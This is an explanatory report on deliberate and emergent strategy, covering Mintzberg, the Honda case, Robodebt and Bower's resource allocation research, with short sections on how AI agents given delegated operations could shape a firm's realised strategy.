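# Emergent Strategy and the Delegation of Operations to AI

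## What are deliberate and emergent strategy?

In management research, deliberate and emergent strategy are two ways an organisation can arrive at a settled course of action. A strategy is deliberate when the organisation's leaders intended it beforehand and then carried it out. It is emergent when many separate actions form a consistent course that the leaders had not planned, even if they had planned something else. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, developed the distinction in the 1970s and refined it with James Waters in the 1980s. Strategy textbooks now routinely teach it.

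### The planning view

The terms are easiest to understand in contrast to the earlier view of strategy. By the early twentieth century, some American manufacturers had grown into multidivisional corporations, firms that ran several largely self-contained businesses under one head office. According to *Competition and business strategy in historical perspective*, their top executives were the first to call for a formal approach to strategy. One of them was Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors from 1923 to 1946.

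The historian Alfred Chandler studied such firms in *Strategy and Structure* (1962). He defined strategy as setting an enterprise's basic long-term goals, and choosing the actions and committing the resources needed to reach them. O'Reilly's *Definitions of corporate strategy* ranks this as the first classic definition. Chandler also admired what Sloan had done at General Motors. In the multidivisional form, the top of the hierarchy kept strategy and delegated operations to lower levels. London Business School's *Strategy and structure redux* reports that Chandler thought the form's chief advantage was that it freed the people responsible for the whole enterprise from routine operations and gave them the time and information to plan for the long term.

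At Harvard Business School, Kenneth Andrews and his colleagues taught strategy using similar ideas. *Strategy Safari* (Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel, 2009) sets out the premises of their approach. Strategy comes from conscious thought, and the chief executive is the strategist. The chief executive weighs the organisation's strengths and weaknesses against the opportunities and threats outside it, then chooses among several possible strategies. Implementation begins only when the chosen strategy is complete. A second group of writers, with Igor Ansoff's *Corporate Strategy* (1965) as an early landmark, turned this rather informal exercise into a series of formal steps. The two groups differed over procedure but agreed that leaders formulate strategy and others implement it. This report calls both approaches "the planning view".

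This portrait comes from critics of the planning view, and Mintzberg and colleagues concede that the view's defenders may find their reading too literal. Michael Porter, the Harvard economist, makes a serious case for the view in a 2005 statement reprinted in *Strategy Safari*. He argues that employees, customers and suppliers bring a firm thousands of ideas a day, and that nearly all of them are inconsistent with its strategy, so somebody has to turn them down. His example is Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier that would have looked like its more expensive rival United if it had served meals. Porter adds that the leader need not have invented the strategy, but must be willing to make the choices and hold people to them.

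### Strategy as a pattern

Mintzberg wanted to study how strategies come about, so he needed a definition that did not assume they were planned. *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". A researcher could then list an organisation's decisions over the years, look for periods of consistency, and ask afterwards whether anyone had intended them. The paper did this for the carmaker Volkswagen from 1934 to 1974 and the United States government's conduct in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973. *Tracking Strategies* later collected the results of Mintzberg's whole research programme, which comprised two government studies and studies of six businesses, an architectural firm, a university and one of its professors, most covering three or four decades.

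By 1985, in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, Mintzberg and Waters had changed the wording from a pattern in a stream of decisions to a pattern in a stream of actions. A researcher can observe an action, such as a factory opening or a product leaving the catalogue, but has to infer the decision behind it, and sometimes nobody can say who made it or when. The word "decision" also implies that somebody committed to the action beforehand, which is part of what the research was meant to find out. Mintzberg and Waters wrote a paper on this difficulty in 1990, and its message was that "decision" is a construct, according to the annotated list of publications on McGill University's page *Henry Mintzberg*.

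With plan and pattern separated, five terms follow:

- Intended strategy is what the leaders plan to do.
- Realised strategy is the pattern in what the organisation actually did.
- Deliberate strategy is the overlap, a realised pattern that the leaders had intended.
- Unrealised strategy is the part of the intention that came to nothing.
- Emergent strategy is a realised pattern that formed without prior intention, or despite it.

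Intended strategy therefore splits into a deliberate part, which is realised, and an unrealised part. Realised strategy combines the deliberate part with whatever emerged. Mintzberg and colleagues illustrate emergent strategy with a company that buys a city hotel, then a restaurant, then a resort hotel, then another city hotel with a restaurant, and then a third such hotel. By testing the market one purchase at a time, the company develops a strategy of owning city hotels with restaurants without ever having decided on it.

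They also suggest that readers ask managers what strategy their organisation has pursued over the past five years, and then what they had intended five years ago. In their experience, most answers fall somewhere between full agreement and none, though this is an impression from talking to managers, not a measurement. Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies* credits Mintzberg with the suggestion that organisations realise only 10 to 30 per cent of their intended strategy. That figure also needs caution, because the textbook cites no study for it and it is hard to see how one would count strategies to get a percentage.

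Emergent strategies can also come from the top of an organisation, and equating "emergent" with "from below" is the first of two common misreadings. Chief executives seize opportunities that were in nobody's plan, and the same textbook suggests that this is the most important single reason why realised strategies depart from intended ones. The hotel company's president, for example, could have decided on all of its purchases.

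The other misreading treats any departure from a plan as an emergent strategy. When cinemas in China closed early in 2020, the film company Huanxi agreed within 24 hours to release its New Year film on the platforms of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in a deal worth $91 million. Oregon State University presents this as emergent strategy. By Mintzberg's definition a single deal is an improvisation, and it becomes part of a strategy only if further releases go the same way. (Some scholars doubt that even a lasting pattern deserves the name of strategy if nobody meant it.)

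### Why the pure cases are rare

Mintzberg and Waters set three conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy. First, the organisation must have had precise intentions, detailed enough to leave no doubt about what it wanted before it acted. Second, virtually everyone who acted for it must have shared those intentions or accepted them from the leaders, so that they belonged to the organisation and not just to one person. Third, events must have followed the intentions exactly, without interference from markets, technology or politics, which requires surroundings that are fully predictable, harmless or under the organisation's control. Few organisations meet even one of these conditions in full, though some come closer than others. According to Oregon State University, national postal services and the Roman Catholic Church can plan in some detail because little around them changes without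 warning.

A strategy is perfectly emergent when an organisation acts consistently over time without any intention. Actions that lack this consistency don't form a strategy. Organisations rarely act without any intention, because someone in them usually wants something. Perfectly emergent strategies are therefore about as rare as perfectly deliberate ones, although an organisation can come close when its surroundings leave it no choice.

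Real strategies lie between the purely deliberate and the purely emergent, and Mintzberg and colleagues think they should. A purely deliberate strategy would mean that the organisation learned nothing while carrying it out, and a purely emergent one would mean that nobody was in control. They illustrate this learning with a supermarket chain that diversified in two directions and could not have worked out by planning alone how each would turn out. Discount stores seemed a natural extension, since customers walk the aisles and pay at a checkout in both, but they did badly because selling goods that go out of fashion was a different trade. Fast-food restaurants seemed remote from groceries but did well. Like the supermarkets, they moved simple, perishable products through an efficient distribution chain.

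### Eight types between the extremes

Mintzberg and Waters placed eight types of strategy on a range from deliberate to emergent. The types differ mainly in who holds the intention, how precise it is, and how much control that person or group has over what others do.

Planned strategies are the most deliberate. Leaders state precise intentions and enforce them through budgets, schedules and other formal controls, which works only in a fairly predictable environment. Entrepreneurial strategies rest on one leader's personal vision. Because the vision is in the leader's head and not written down in detail, the leader can change it quickly, which allows new elements to emerge. Ideological strategies rest on beliefs that all members share, as in some religious orders and political movements. They are also fairly deliberate, and they are hard to change because no single person can revise what everyone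 believes.

In an umbrella strategy, leaders set outer limits or general targets and let others act as they judge best within them. A company's leaders may decide to move upmarket, for example, but leave open which products to sell, when, and in which countries. The limits are deliberate, while the pattern of actions within them is emergent. Mintzberg and Waters also call this kind of strategy deliberately emergent, because the leaders have chosen to let others work out the details, usually because conditions are too complicated for head office to follow. When a subordinate's promising project falls just outside the limits, the leaders have to stop it or move the limits. If they keep moving the limits, they are following the strategy as much as setting it.

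In a process strategy, leaders control how strategy is made and leave its content to others. They decide whom to hire and promote, how to divide the organisation into units, and what procedure a proposal must go through. The head office of a conglomerate often works this way. It appoints the division heads and designs the planning system, and the division heads decide what to make and sell. Such leaders can have a great deal of influence without choosing any products, but they may learn what the strategy is only after it has formed.

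The last three types lie towards the emergent end. An unconnected strategy belongs to a person or unit with only loose ties to the rest of the organisation, such as a film-maker in a large public studio who keeps making experimental films. It may be entirely deliberate for that person or unit, but it is emergent for the organisation. A consensus strategy forms when many people adjust to one another and converge on the same thing without central direction, often because others copied what one of them tried. An imposed strategy comes from outside the organisation, as when a minister orders a state-owned airline to fly a particular aircraft, or when the market leaves a firm only one workable option. Leaders sometimes adopt an imposed strategy as their own, and it then becomes deliberate.

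### A worked example

A hypothetical firm with 25 employees sells and services espresso machines. In January its managing director writes a plan to place 35 per cent of its machines in hotels, up from 20 per cent, and to open a branch in a second city by the autumn.

| Month | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| January | The plan goes to all staff | Managing director |
| February | Two new salespeople start work on hotel accounts | Managing director |
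| March | To keep a café's custom, the firm takes four old machines in part-exchange | Service manager |
| April | A hotel group orders 60 machines | Head of sales |
| May | The workshop repairs the four old machines and rents them by the month to cafés that cannot afford new ones | Service manager |
| June | A standard rental contract comes into use; each contract is small enough to need no higher approval | Finance clerk |
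| July | The branch waits, because rents in the second city exceed the budget | Managing director |
| August | The firm buys 60 used machines at a bankrupt chain's auction, with money set aside for the branch | Purchasing clerk |
| September | Two of the five technicians move from installation to refurbishing | Service manager |
| October | A second hotel group orders 50 machines | Head of sales |
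| November | Salespeople begin to offer small cafés a rental first, since those contracts close within a week | Sales staff |
| December | The branch drops out of next year's budget | Managing director |

Over the year the firm placed 400 machines. Hotels took 136 of them, or 34 per cent, one percentage point short of the target, so the move towards hotels is deliberate strategy. The branch, which the firm planned but abandoned, is unrealised strategy. The firm rented another 84 machines, or 21 per cent, to small cafés, although it had no rental business in January. This business is emergent strategy because nobody decided to enter it, yet it now has its own contract, stock, staff and sales routine. Each step towards it had a sensible local reason, and the largest step used money freed by abandoning the branch.

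Small changes to the story would change the label. If the service manager had wanted a rental business from the start and worked quietly towards it, the strategy would be unconnected, meaning deliberate for him but emergent for the firm. If the managing director had looked at the contracts in June and told everyone to carry on, the strategy would have been deliberate from then on.

### Giving work to AI agents

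Humans fill every role in the table, but software could now do some of their work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to respond to text with more text. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a stock database, an e-mail account or an ordering system. An agent can therefore place an order itself if it has access to the ordering system, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves every action to its user. At each step, the model outputs the name of a tool and the details of how to use it. Ordinary software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to produce the next step. The cycle repeats until the agent completes the task, reaches a limit on time or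 money, or hands the matter back to a person.

A manager who delegates lets someone else make decisions for which she remains answerable. How much she delegates to an agent depends on what she assigns it. If she assigns it a task, such as copying the terms of 84 rental contracts into a new form, she has settled the result in advance and can check the work against her instruction, so the agent decides only how to do the work.

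By contrast, an agent with €40,000 to spend on used machines this quarter, and a rule against buying any machine more than eight years old, decides which machines the firm will own and so, to some extent, which customers it can serve next year. Even if every purchase follows the rule, the purchases together may form a pattern that the rule does not specify. This arrangement has the form of a small umbrella strategy, although Mintzberg and Waters had human subordinates in mind.

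A goal leaves even more for the agent to decide. If the manager tells an agent to get the firm's machines into more small cafés, it has to work out the means, which could be lower prices, advertising, rentals, or technicians taken away from the hotels. In practice she will mix the three, and the agent's permissions matter as much as her wording. An agent with a sweeping goal can only make proposals if it has no authority to spend, while one with a modest budget makes commitments for the firm every day if nobody checks its purchases.

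These definitions apply whether or not an AI system has intentions of its own. A realised strategy is a pattern in what the organisation did, and that includes an agent's purchases on the firm's behalf, just as it included the clerk's. If an AI agent had bought the 60 machines in August, the firm would have ended the year in the same rental business.

In Chandler's account of General Motors, leaders who delegate routine operations keep control of strategy and gain time to think about it. If Mintzberg is right that part of an organisation's strategy forms in those operations, then an organisation that delegates its daily operations to AI systems may also let those systems shape part of its strategy, whatever goals its leaders state.

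## When do many small decisions amount to a strategy?

The espresso firm's rental business grew out of a part-exchange, some repairs, a standard contract and an auction. Over the same months the firm presumably also bought paper, mended a van and changed its telephone supplier, and nobody would call that a strategy. Management scholars disagree about which test should distinguish the two sets of decisions.

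### Four candidate tests

Mintzberg's own test for a strategy is consistency over time, which is probably too easy to pass. A firm that pays every supplier on the last permitted day for ten years acts consistently, but this is a bookkeeping habit rather than a strategy.

A second possible test is whether the decisions affect the firm's competitive position by changing which customers it can win or how its rivals can respond. Decisions about late payment normally fail this test. A merger passes it, but a single merger is not a pattern of decisions.

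Cost of reversal is how much the firm would lose by going back. The espresso firm rents out its machines by the month, so it could leave the business within weeks and sell them. Its rentals are consistent but cheap to undo. A ten-year lease on a workshop would be expensive to undo, even though it is a single decision signed in one afternoon.

The remaining candidate is recognition, where someone notices the pattern and starts to treat it as a direction. Mintzberg leans towards this at times. In an interview that Puyt and Antoniou (2026) published in *Perspectives in Strategy*, he retells IKEA's story of how it came to sell unassembled furniture. A worker took the legs off a table to fit it into his car, and for Mintzberg the strategic moment came when somebody realised that customers would have the same problem. His 1978 definition, however, requires no such moment, so selling enough tables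 with their legs off would count as a strategy even if nobody noticed the pattern. Requiring recognition is also awkward because a firm with inattentive managers would then have no emergent strategy, however far it had moved.

One could also stop distinguishing a strategy from a collection of small decisions. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron (2016), in *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda*, count as strategy the whole collection of choices that bear on a firm's activities and transactions, which would include most or all of its small decisions. For most purposes, it seems better to treat consistency as showing that a pattern exists, and the costs and competitive effects as showing whether it matters.

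### Honda in America, told twice

Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market is the case scholars have argued over most. In 1975 the British government published a report on its failing motorcycle industry, commissioned from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an American consultancy. *Learning from Japan?* (Mair, 1999) describes the report and traces how later writers interpreted it. British manufacturers' share of the North American market had fallen from 11 per cent in 1968 to 1 per cent in 1974, when Honda alone held 43 per cent.

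BCG attributed Honda's lead to low costs, which it explained with the experience curve, the idea that the cost of making each unit falls as a firm's accumulated output grows. Japanese makers had produced huge numbers of small motorcycles for their home market during the 1950s, so their costs were already low when they turned to export markets. Low prices won them market share, and the extra sales lowered their costs further. Honda then did the same with larger motorcycles, while British makers retreated from each class that stopped making money. However, BCG had no figures for Honda's costs and estimated them from falling prices. Its evidence that anyone had planned all this was even weaker. According to Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, it included a personnel director's remark that Honda asked prospective dealers about their share of the local market.

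Richard Pascale, who studied Japanese management, interviewed the managers who had opened Honda's American business, and he published their account in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, who headed the new subsidiary, told him that they had no definite strategy for winning the market. They arrived in Los Angeles in 1959 with 300 motorcycles, arbitrarily split equally among four models, and expected the larger ones to sell best. By the spring of 1960, some 40 dealers were selling about 100 motorcycles a month, most of them large. Then the large ones began to leak oil and their clutches failed, because Honda had not designed them for American riding, and Kawashima had to recall them.

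That left the Super Cub, a 50cc machine that headquarters did not expect to sell and that motorcycle dealers had shown little interest in. Kawashima's team placed it with sporting-goods shops, hardware stores and lawnmower repairers. American sales rose from 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965. Even the advertising campaign that made Honda famous, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", began only in 1963, when sales were already climbing. Kawashima had favoured a different proposal until his head of sales persuaded him to change his mind. Pascale concluded that Honda had arrived at its success without planning it.

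The two accounts conflict less than their reputation suggests. Mair shows that BCG covered Honda's market entry in 1959 and 1960 in two short passages and spent the rest of its analysis on the late 1960s and early 1970s. Pascale quoted one of those passages, then quoted at much greater length a Harvard teaching case that had added its own detail and success-story tone. BCG was mostly explaining how Honda beat the British in larger motorcycles, while Pascale was explaining how Honda got started with small ones. The accounts are compatible because a firm can enter a market by accident and then deliberately exploit a cost advantage there.

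### What each side conceded in 1996

*The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (Mintzberg, 1996) collected old and new writings on the case for the *California Management Review*. In it, Michael Goold, who co-wrote the BCG report, defended the report as advice to an industry in crisis. He had admitted in 1992 that it did not examine how Honda formed its strategy. He now also conceded that it had failed to give the British firms a workable answer, and that BCG's kind of analysis can test a strategy but cannot generate one. But he did not accept that Mintzberg and Pascale had anything better to offer, because trying out motorcycle models and learning from the results takes money, and the British firms were nearly bankrupt.

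Mintzberg replied that the report had misled readers by inferring how Honda made its strategy, and had encouraged managers to stay in their offices and analyse competitors. He said he was recommending exposure to surprise, not random experiments, and he conceded that Honda had used its production experience and volume, though only after learning which machine Americans would buy. He also pointed out that the British industry had declined further after the report, but this is a weak argument because the industry was close to collapse before BCG arrived.

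Pascale conceded the least, and used his contribution to extend his case to flexible forms of organisation. Richard Rumelt, a strategy scholar who had written a teaching case based on the BCG report, made the fairest assessment of the evidence. He wrote that BCG's data could not prove Honda had intended its expansion, and that Pascale's evidence of an improvised start could not rule out a coherent logic behind the expansion between 1960 and 1980.

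Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron later found a decision that fits neither story well. In the spring of 1960 the department-store chain Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half of what the subsidiary sold that year. Kawashima refused without consulting his former mentor Takeo Fujisawa, Honda's chief strategist. He was not following an order, and an opportunist would surely have accepted. Drawing on recorded interviews with Kawashima and their own interview with a surviving colleague, the two scholars argue that he followed precedents Fujisawa had set, and so acted on a guess about what Fujisawa would want. They consider such a decision neither deliberate nor emergent, because the superior's intention was hypothetical. Mintzberg and Waters could answer that it was deliberate for Kawashima, but that would not settle whether it was deliberate for Honda. Casadesus-Masanell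 and Heilbron's evidence also shares a weakness with Pascale's, since it consists partly of memories recorded decades after the event.

### Three objections

Anyone who looks for a pattern in a long enough record will find one. Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, observes that each theorist found his own theory in Honda, and concludes that there is no true story to debate. Mair gives an example from BCG's own writers. In the early 1980s Honda fought off Yamaha in Japan, raising its market share from 38 to 43 per cent in eighteen months while Yamaha's fell from 37 to 23. In 1985 two BCG writers credited price cuts, promotions and many new models. By 1990, when BCG was promoting competition on speed, a retelling gave most of the credit to the new models. Some later authors even got basic facts wrong, writing that Honda had brought Super Cubs to America only for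 its own staff to ride, although they made up a quarter of the first shipment.

Mintzberg's method offers some protection against invented patterns, because researchers list the decisions before they look for a pattern. A stricter check would be to identify a pattern in the early years and see whether later decisions fit it. In the espresso firm, someone who had spotted the rental business in September could have predicted that salespeople would soon start offering rentals first. Kay's scepticism is justified when a theorist picks the episode and the explanation together, but that doesn't show that every pattern is invented.

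Another objection to emergent strategy is that strategy requires purpose. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, describe the common core of most definitions as "a purposive process" in which decision makers select actions to bring about a desired future. Under this definition, an unintended pattern is not a strategy but perhaps drift. The restriction is reasonable, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a strategy without a purpose to fail. Defenders of emergent strategy can reply that the individual decisions usually have a purpose. The clerk who bought 60 machines at auction wanted a bargain, and the firm entered the rental trade even though its decisions had no overall purpose. That outcome would still need explaining if it were not called a strategy.

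Ansoff, whom Mintzberg had classed with the planning school, replied in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1991. He argued that describing how strategies emerge gives managers no usable guidance, and that trial and error is too slow when conditions change quickly. Explicit analysis, he said, saves time and money by ruling out options that will probably fail at the start. Puyt and Antoniou add that Ansoff claimed to belong to a "holistic school", concerned with the processes and capabilities that make strategies work as well as with planning, though Mintzberg told them he remembered nothing about it.

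Mintzberg replied to Ansoff with the example of Honda. The Super Cub was the kind of probable non-starter that a planning process would have discarded, so he scored the debate one–nil to learning. The example shows that planning can discard a winner, but one case cannot show how often it does so, or how many real non-starters it stops. Mintzberg gives a more constructive answer in *Rethinking strategic planning*. He says that strategic planning should have been called strategic programming, because it works out the consequences of strategies that a leader's vision or people's learning has already created. Managers therefore still have a role on the emergent view. They stay close to operations, notice the strategies forming there, and plan once they know what they are planning for. Mintzberg's answer does not address Goold's point about firms that lack the time or money to experiment. According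 to Puyt and Antoniou, the debate was never definitively settled.

### Routines that become policy

The same problem arises in government, where competitive position hardly matters. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have too many cases and considerable discretion, so they develop routines to cope, such as sorting people into types or giving more time to those likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy. For example, a legislature may promise every claimant individual attention, but the policy in practice is ten minutes and a standard form if that is what each office gives them.

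In the scheme known as Robodebt, which Australia's government introduced in 2015 to recover alleged overpayments of welfare benefits, software applied the routine. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual income from tax records. Where the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, it spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment on record. Suppose a student's tax record shows that she earned A$13,000 over a full year, but she actually earned A$1,000 a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported none. This creates a debt that she does not owe, because the law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

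In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that the 2015 proposal to Cabinet misled ministers about the need for new legislation. Before the report, the government had already stopped relying on averaging alone and, in 2020, had agreed to refund about A$721 million.

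Robodebt was only partly emergent, since ministers wanted savings and officials chose averaging on purpose. But the rule also moved the burden of proof from the government to hundreds of thousands of citizens, which amounted to a new policy that Parliament had never enacted. Lipsky's welfare workers could depart from a routine when a case looked wrong, whereas the software applied one rule to everybody. Its perfect consistency therefore took no effort and was no sign that anyone had thought the policy through. The software was also ordinary automation and did not need to be capable of judgement.

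### What the definition does to the question about AI

Suppose an AI agent has €40,000 a quarter to spend on used espresso machines. For a year it buys mostly small models because they offer the best condition for the price, and salespeople rent them to small cafés because those are the machines in stock. By Mintzberg's definition, the agent has helped form the firm's strategy, even if nobody has noticed. If strategy is defined by competitive position, the agent has done so only if its purchases change which cafés the firm can win as customers. If it is defined by cost of reversal, the answer depends on how much the firm could sell the machines for.

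If strategy requires recognition, there is no strategy until somebody sees what the stock has become and decides to continue. If that person is the manager, she has made the strategy, though she chose from the options that the agent's purchases left her. Csaszar and colleagues' definition requires a decision maker who selects actions for the sake of a desired future. A manager who set only a budget and an age limit did not choose the rental business, and it is unclear whether the agent could count as the decision maker. Someone who thinks strategy requires human purposes can therefore say that the firm never delegated it, even while the firm moves into a business that none of its leaders chose.

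Kawashima's refusal of Montgomery Ward suggests a harder case, in which a firm gives an agent the record of its leaders' past decisions and instructs it to choose as they would. The agent might then make purchases that the leaders would have intended if they had known there was a choice to make. Those purchases would be emergent by Mintzberg's definition, although the leaders might well recognise them as their own.

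## How do investment decisions inside a firm form its strategy?

The espresso firm drifted into rentals partly because each contract was small enough to need no approval from above. A large investment, such as a new factory, does need senior approval. Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School studied how firms approve such projects through the resource allocation process, the chain of proposals, sponsorship and approvals by which a firm commits money, people and capacity. He concluded that most of the choosing happens before the final approval, so signing off on large investments may give leaders less control over strategy than it appears to.

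### Bower's model

Finance textbooks treat investment mainly as a calculation. Staff estimate how much cash each project will bring in, discount the later sums because money next year is worth less than money now, and recommend the projects worth more than they cost. This assumes that the projects already exist in comparable form. *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (Bower, 1986; first published in 1970) follows four investment projects from inception to approval by top management. Bower spent two years observing one large, diversified chemical company, according to *Resource Allocation Process* (Manukonda, 2013), a review of the research that followed.

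Bower identified three processes. In the first, which he called definition, people close to the product work out what to build, how large it should be, whom it will serve and how much it will sell. They usually start because their present equipment can't deliver the results their superiors expect.

Impetus is the largely social and political process that determines which projects reach the finance committee. A middle manager can sponsor only some proposals, and she risks her reputation on each one because her superiors will remember how her projects turned out. Top managers then approve most of the proposals that reach them.

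The third process sets the structural context, meaning the measures, rewards, reporting lines and rules that shape what people propose. Top managers control most of this context. It affects definition and impetus long before anyone at headquarters hears of a particular project, because people tend to propose what the firm measures and rewards.

People at each level also think about a project differently. The front line thinks about products and markets, while top managers think about the company and its environment. Middle managers have to understand both and weigh one unit's needs against those of the whole firm. Manukonda stresses that Bower's stages describe kinds of work and not ranks, so in a smaller firm one person may do the work of two levels.

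### One project from start to finish

In an invented example, a packaging group has five divisions, and its finance committee must approve any investment above €3 million. The group's plant for plastic coffee-cup lids is at full capacity and delivering late, so its staff are losing their bonuses. The plant engineer thinks the group could either extend the plastic line for €4 million or build a line for moulded-fibre lids for €12 million. The product manager prefers fibre because a coffee chain has told him it may stop buying plastic. He and the engineer drop the extension and write a proposal for the fibre line.

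Under the group's rules, an investment must earn back its cost within four years. Each lid should bring in one cent more than it costs to make, so sales from the new line have to reach 300 million lids a year. The product manager thinks sales could be anywhere between 240 million and 400 million. He enters 330 million, which gives a payback of 3.6 years.

A division head has three proposals and decides to sponsor the one for a fibre packaging line, because growth in her division will help her get promoted. She has the drawings improved and speaks to two committee members before the meeting. The committee asks about energy prices and approves the project in twenty minutes. Two years later the group has engineers, suppliers and customers for fibre packaging, and a second fibre line would cost less than the first.

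| Person | What they knew | How they could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant engineer | A plastic extension would have cured the late deliveries for a third of the price | By writing up the extension instead |
| Product manager | The coffee chain had signed nothing, and sales might be as low as 240 million | By entering a forecast below 300 million |
| Division head | This product manager's forecasts usually run about a fifth too high | By sponsoring one of the other two proposals |
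| Finance committee | The group's debts, and what the other four divisions wanted to spend | By voting against it |

If the division head had cut the forecast by a fifth, to 264 million lids, the payback time would have risen to four and a half years and the project would have failed the test. She was not necessarily dishonest, and may have thought that the coffee chain's worries about plastic mattered more than the formula allowed for. But the committee never learned that there was such a judgement to make, or that a cheaper remedy existed. Two people at one plant had already chosen fibre over plastic, and the committee decided only whether to approve the fibre line.

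An AI agent could have had the same influence without any authority to spend. If the engineer had asked one to prepare the case for new capacity, and it had ranked the plastic extension too low to mention, the committee would have faced the same narrow choice.

### What a high approval rate means

A committee that approves nearly every proposal may still control what the firm invests in, because middle managers know what it likes and hold back whatever it would refuse. A powerful committee and a powerless one may therefore both have a high approval rate. A better test is whether the proposals change when the leaders change their minds. If the leaders start to worry about debt and the division heads soon begin to send up smaller projects, the leaders have real influence even though they still reject almost nothing.

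Leaders can also change the structural context. Suppose the packaging group cuts the permitted payback time from four years to three. The fibre line would then need sales of 400 million lids, the top of the product manager's range. He might give up, and headquarters would have stopped a project it had never heard of. He might just as easily enter 400 million and hope that sales reach it. Leaders who rely on rules alone can't easily tell which has happened, because the proposals that reach them meet the payback limit either way.

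Manukonda concludes from Bower's work that strategy can follow structure, because in Bower's company the structural context shaped the commitments that made up the realised strategy. Chandler had argued that structure follows strategy, meaning that a firm chooses a direction and then reorganises to pursue it. Both can be true at different times. In the 1980s Robert Burgelman, a strategy scholar at Stanford, reconciled the two views by separating proposals that fit the current strategy from those that fall outside it.

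Bower's later work with Clark Gilbert extended the argument well beyond factories. In an interview quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Does your firm seem to have one strategy in theory and another* (2006), they say that a company's strategy is the sum of what its managers do, which ideas they bring forward and which of those get funded. Staff time and management attention are resources too, and nobody formally requests most of them.

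### BellSouth and US West

One approval rarely settles a strategy, because a new business needs money repeatedly. Tomo Noda and Bower studied these later rounds of funding in *Strategy Making as Iterated Processes of Resource Allocation* (1996) by comparing how BellSouth, in the south-east, and US West, in the west, developed mobile telephone businesses. Both were among the seven regional companies formed from the local operations of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, when it broke up in 1984. They had the same parent and starting date, and they faced the same new technology under the same national regulator. These shared conditions cannot explain why BellSouth committed itself more and more heavily to mobile telephony while US West drew back, agreeing in 1994 to combine its mobile business with that of another operator, AirTouch.

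Noda and Bower traced the difference to the context that the companies' leaders had set at the beginning, before anyone knew how large the market would be. The leaders had only a rough idea of what they wanted their companies to become. At US West they put more weight on diversification and early financial returns, and the managers of the mobile business shaped their proposals to fit those priorities. Good first results then raised the leaders' confidence and increased the next round of funding, while disappointing results lowered both.

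Suppose two new units each start with a budget of €10 million. One meets its target every year and its budget grows by 20 per cent each time, while the other misses every year and its budget shrinks by 20 per cent each time. After five years the first has about €24.9 million and the second about €3.3 million, although no manager decided that one should have more than seven times the budget of the other.

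The targets matter as much as the performance. If both units lose €2 million in their first year, the loss is good news in a firm that expected to lose €3 million and bad news in one that expected to break even. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) argues that firms shelter a young business from the market for a while, but meanwhile apply their own tests, which may differ from those of outside investors. Where several people hold independent budgets, a project that fails one person's test may still pass another's.

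A comparison of two companies can't establish how much of the divergence came from context. BellSouth served nine south-eastern states, while US West served fourteen, including some of the most sparsely populated in the country, so their early results may have differed for reasons that had little to do with management. The study provides stronger evidence that commitment grew or shrank in steps, in response to results, than about what caused the first difference. Manukonda also reads it as showing the influence of the stock market, which would mean that the context the leaders initially set was partly a response to market pressure.

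### When nobody proposes the closure

The process Bower describes depends on someone wanting to make a proposal, a weakness that Donald Sull examined in detail. People will readily propose a new plant and stake their reputations on it, but few plant managers will propose closing their own plant, and division heads gain little by proposing to shrink their own division. A firm with an excellent process for choosing investments can therefore have almost no process for ending them.

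Sull's main case was Firestone, a leading American tyre maker that faced competition in the 1970s from the radial tyre, a European design that lasted much longer than the older American kind. Because radials needed replacing less often, they also left too many tyre factories. *The Dynamics of Standing Still* (Sull, 1999) argues that Firestone did respond, by speeding up the activities that had made it successful. According to a summary of Sull's work on Management And Accounting Web, Firestone invested in making radials but didn't change its production methods enough to reach the quality they required. It also took too long to close the plants that made the older tyres.

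Large-scale closures began in 1980, after John Nevin arrived from the television maker Zenith to run Firestone. Nevin could order them because, as an outsider, he had no old plant to defend and did not need to wait for a proposal. The closures came too late to keep the company independent, and the Japanese tyre maker Bridgestone bought it in 1988. Sull returned to the problem in *No exit* (2005), whose subtitle refers to both the failure of bottom-up processes and the role of "top-down disinvestment".

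An exit from a business doesn't have to start at the top. Intel's lower-level managers had moved most of its business out of memory chips before its leaders decided to exit. But Firestone's case shows why a firm can't count on this. If staff will lose their jobs when the old business closes, leaders can't judge from their silence whether it should continue.

Leaders may also have to step in when an investment is too big for any one division. Thomas Eisenmann and Bower studied media groups whose chief executives pushed through commitments that joined several businesses. No division head had the budget, the knowledge or the appetite for risk to propose them. Manukonda notes that such interventions are risky because senior managers have biases and may miss what people lower down know, and those people may put little effort into a project they had no part in. In a related study, Eisenmann found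 that chief executives who owned more of their company's shares took larger risks, so the results of moving a decision up from the divisions also depend on who makes it.

### Advice to leaders

*From Resource Allocation to Strategy*, a 2005 volume edited by Bower and Gilbert, collects this research and argues that realised strategy often comes less from formal statements than from resource commitments made at every level of the firm. Later contributors found influences that Bower's original model had left out or barely mentioned. Bower and Clayton Christensen found that powerful customers in the disk-drive industry could in effect decide which projects got funded. Walter Kuemmerle compared how established firms and start-ups invested in research abroad, and found that extra layers of middle management put a firm at a disadvantage by creating more political conflict with operating managers.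 Gilbert showed that two firms with the same structure could define and select projects quite differently if their managers saw the situation differently.

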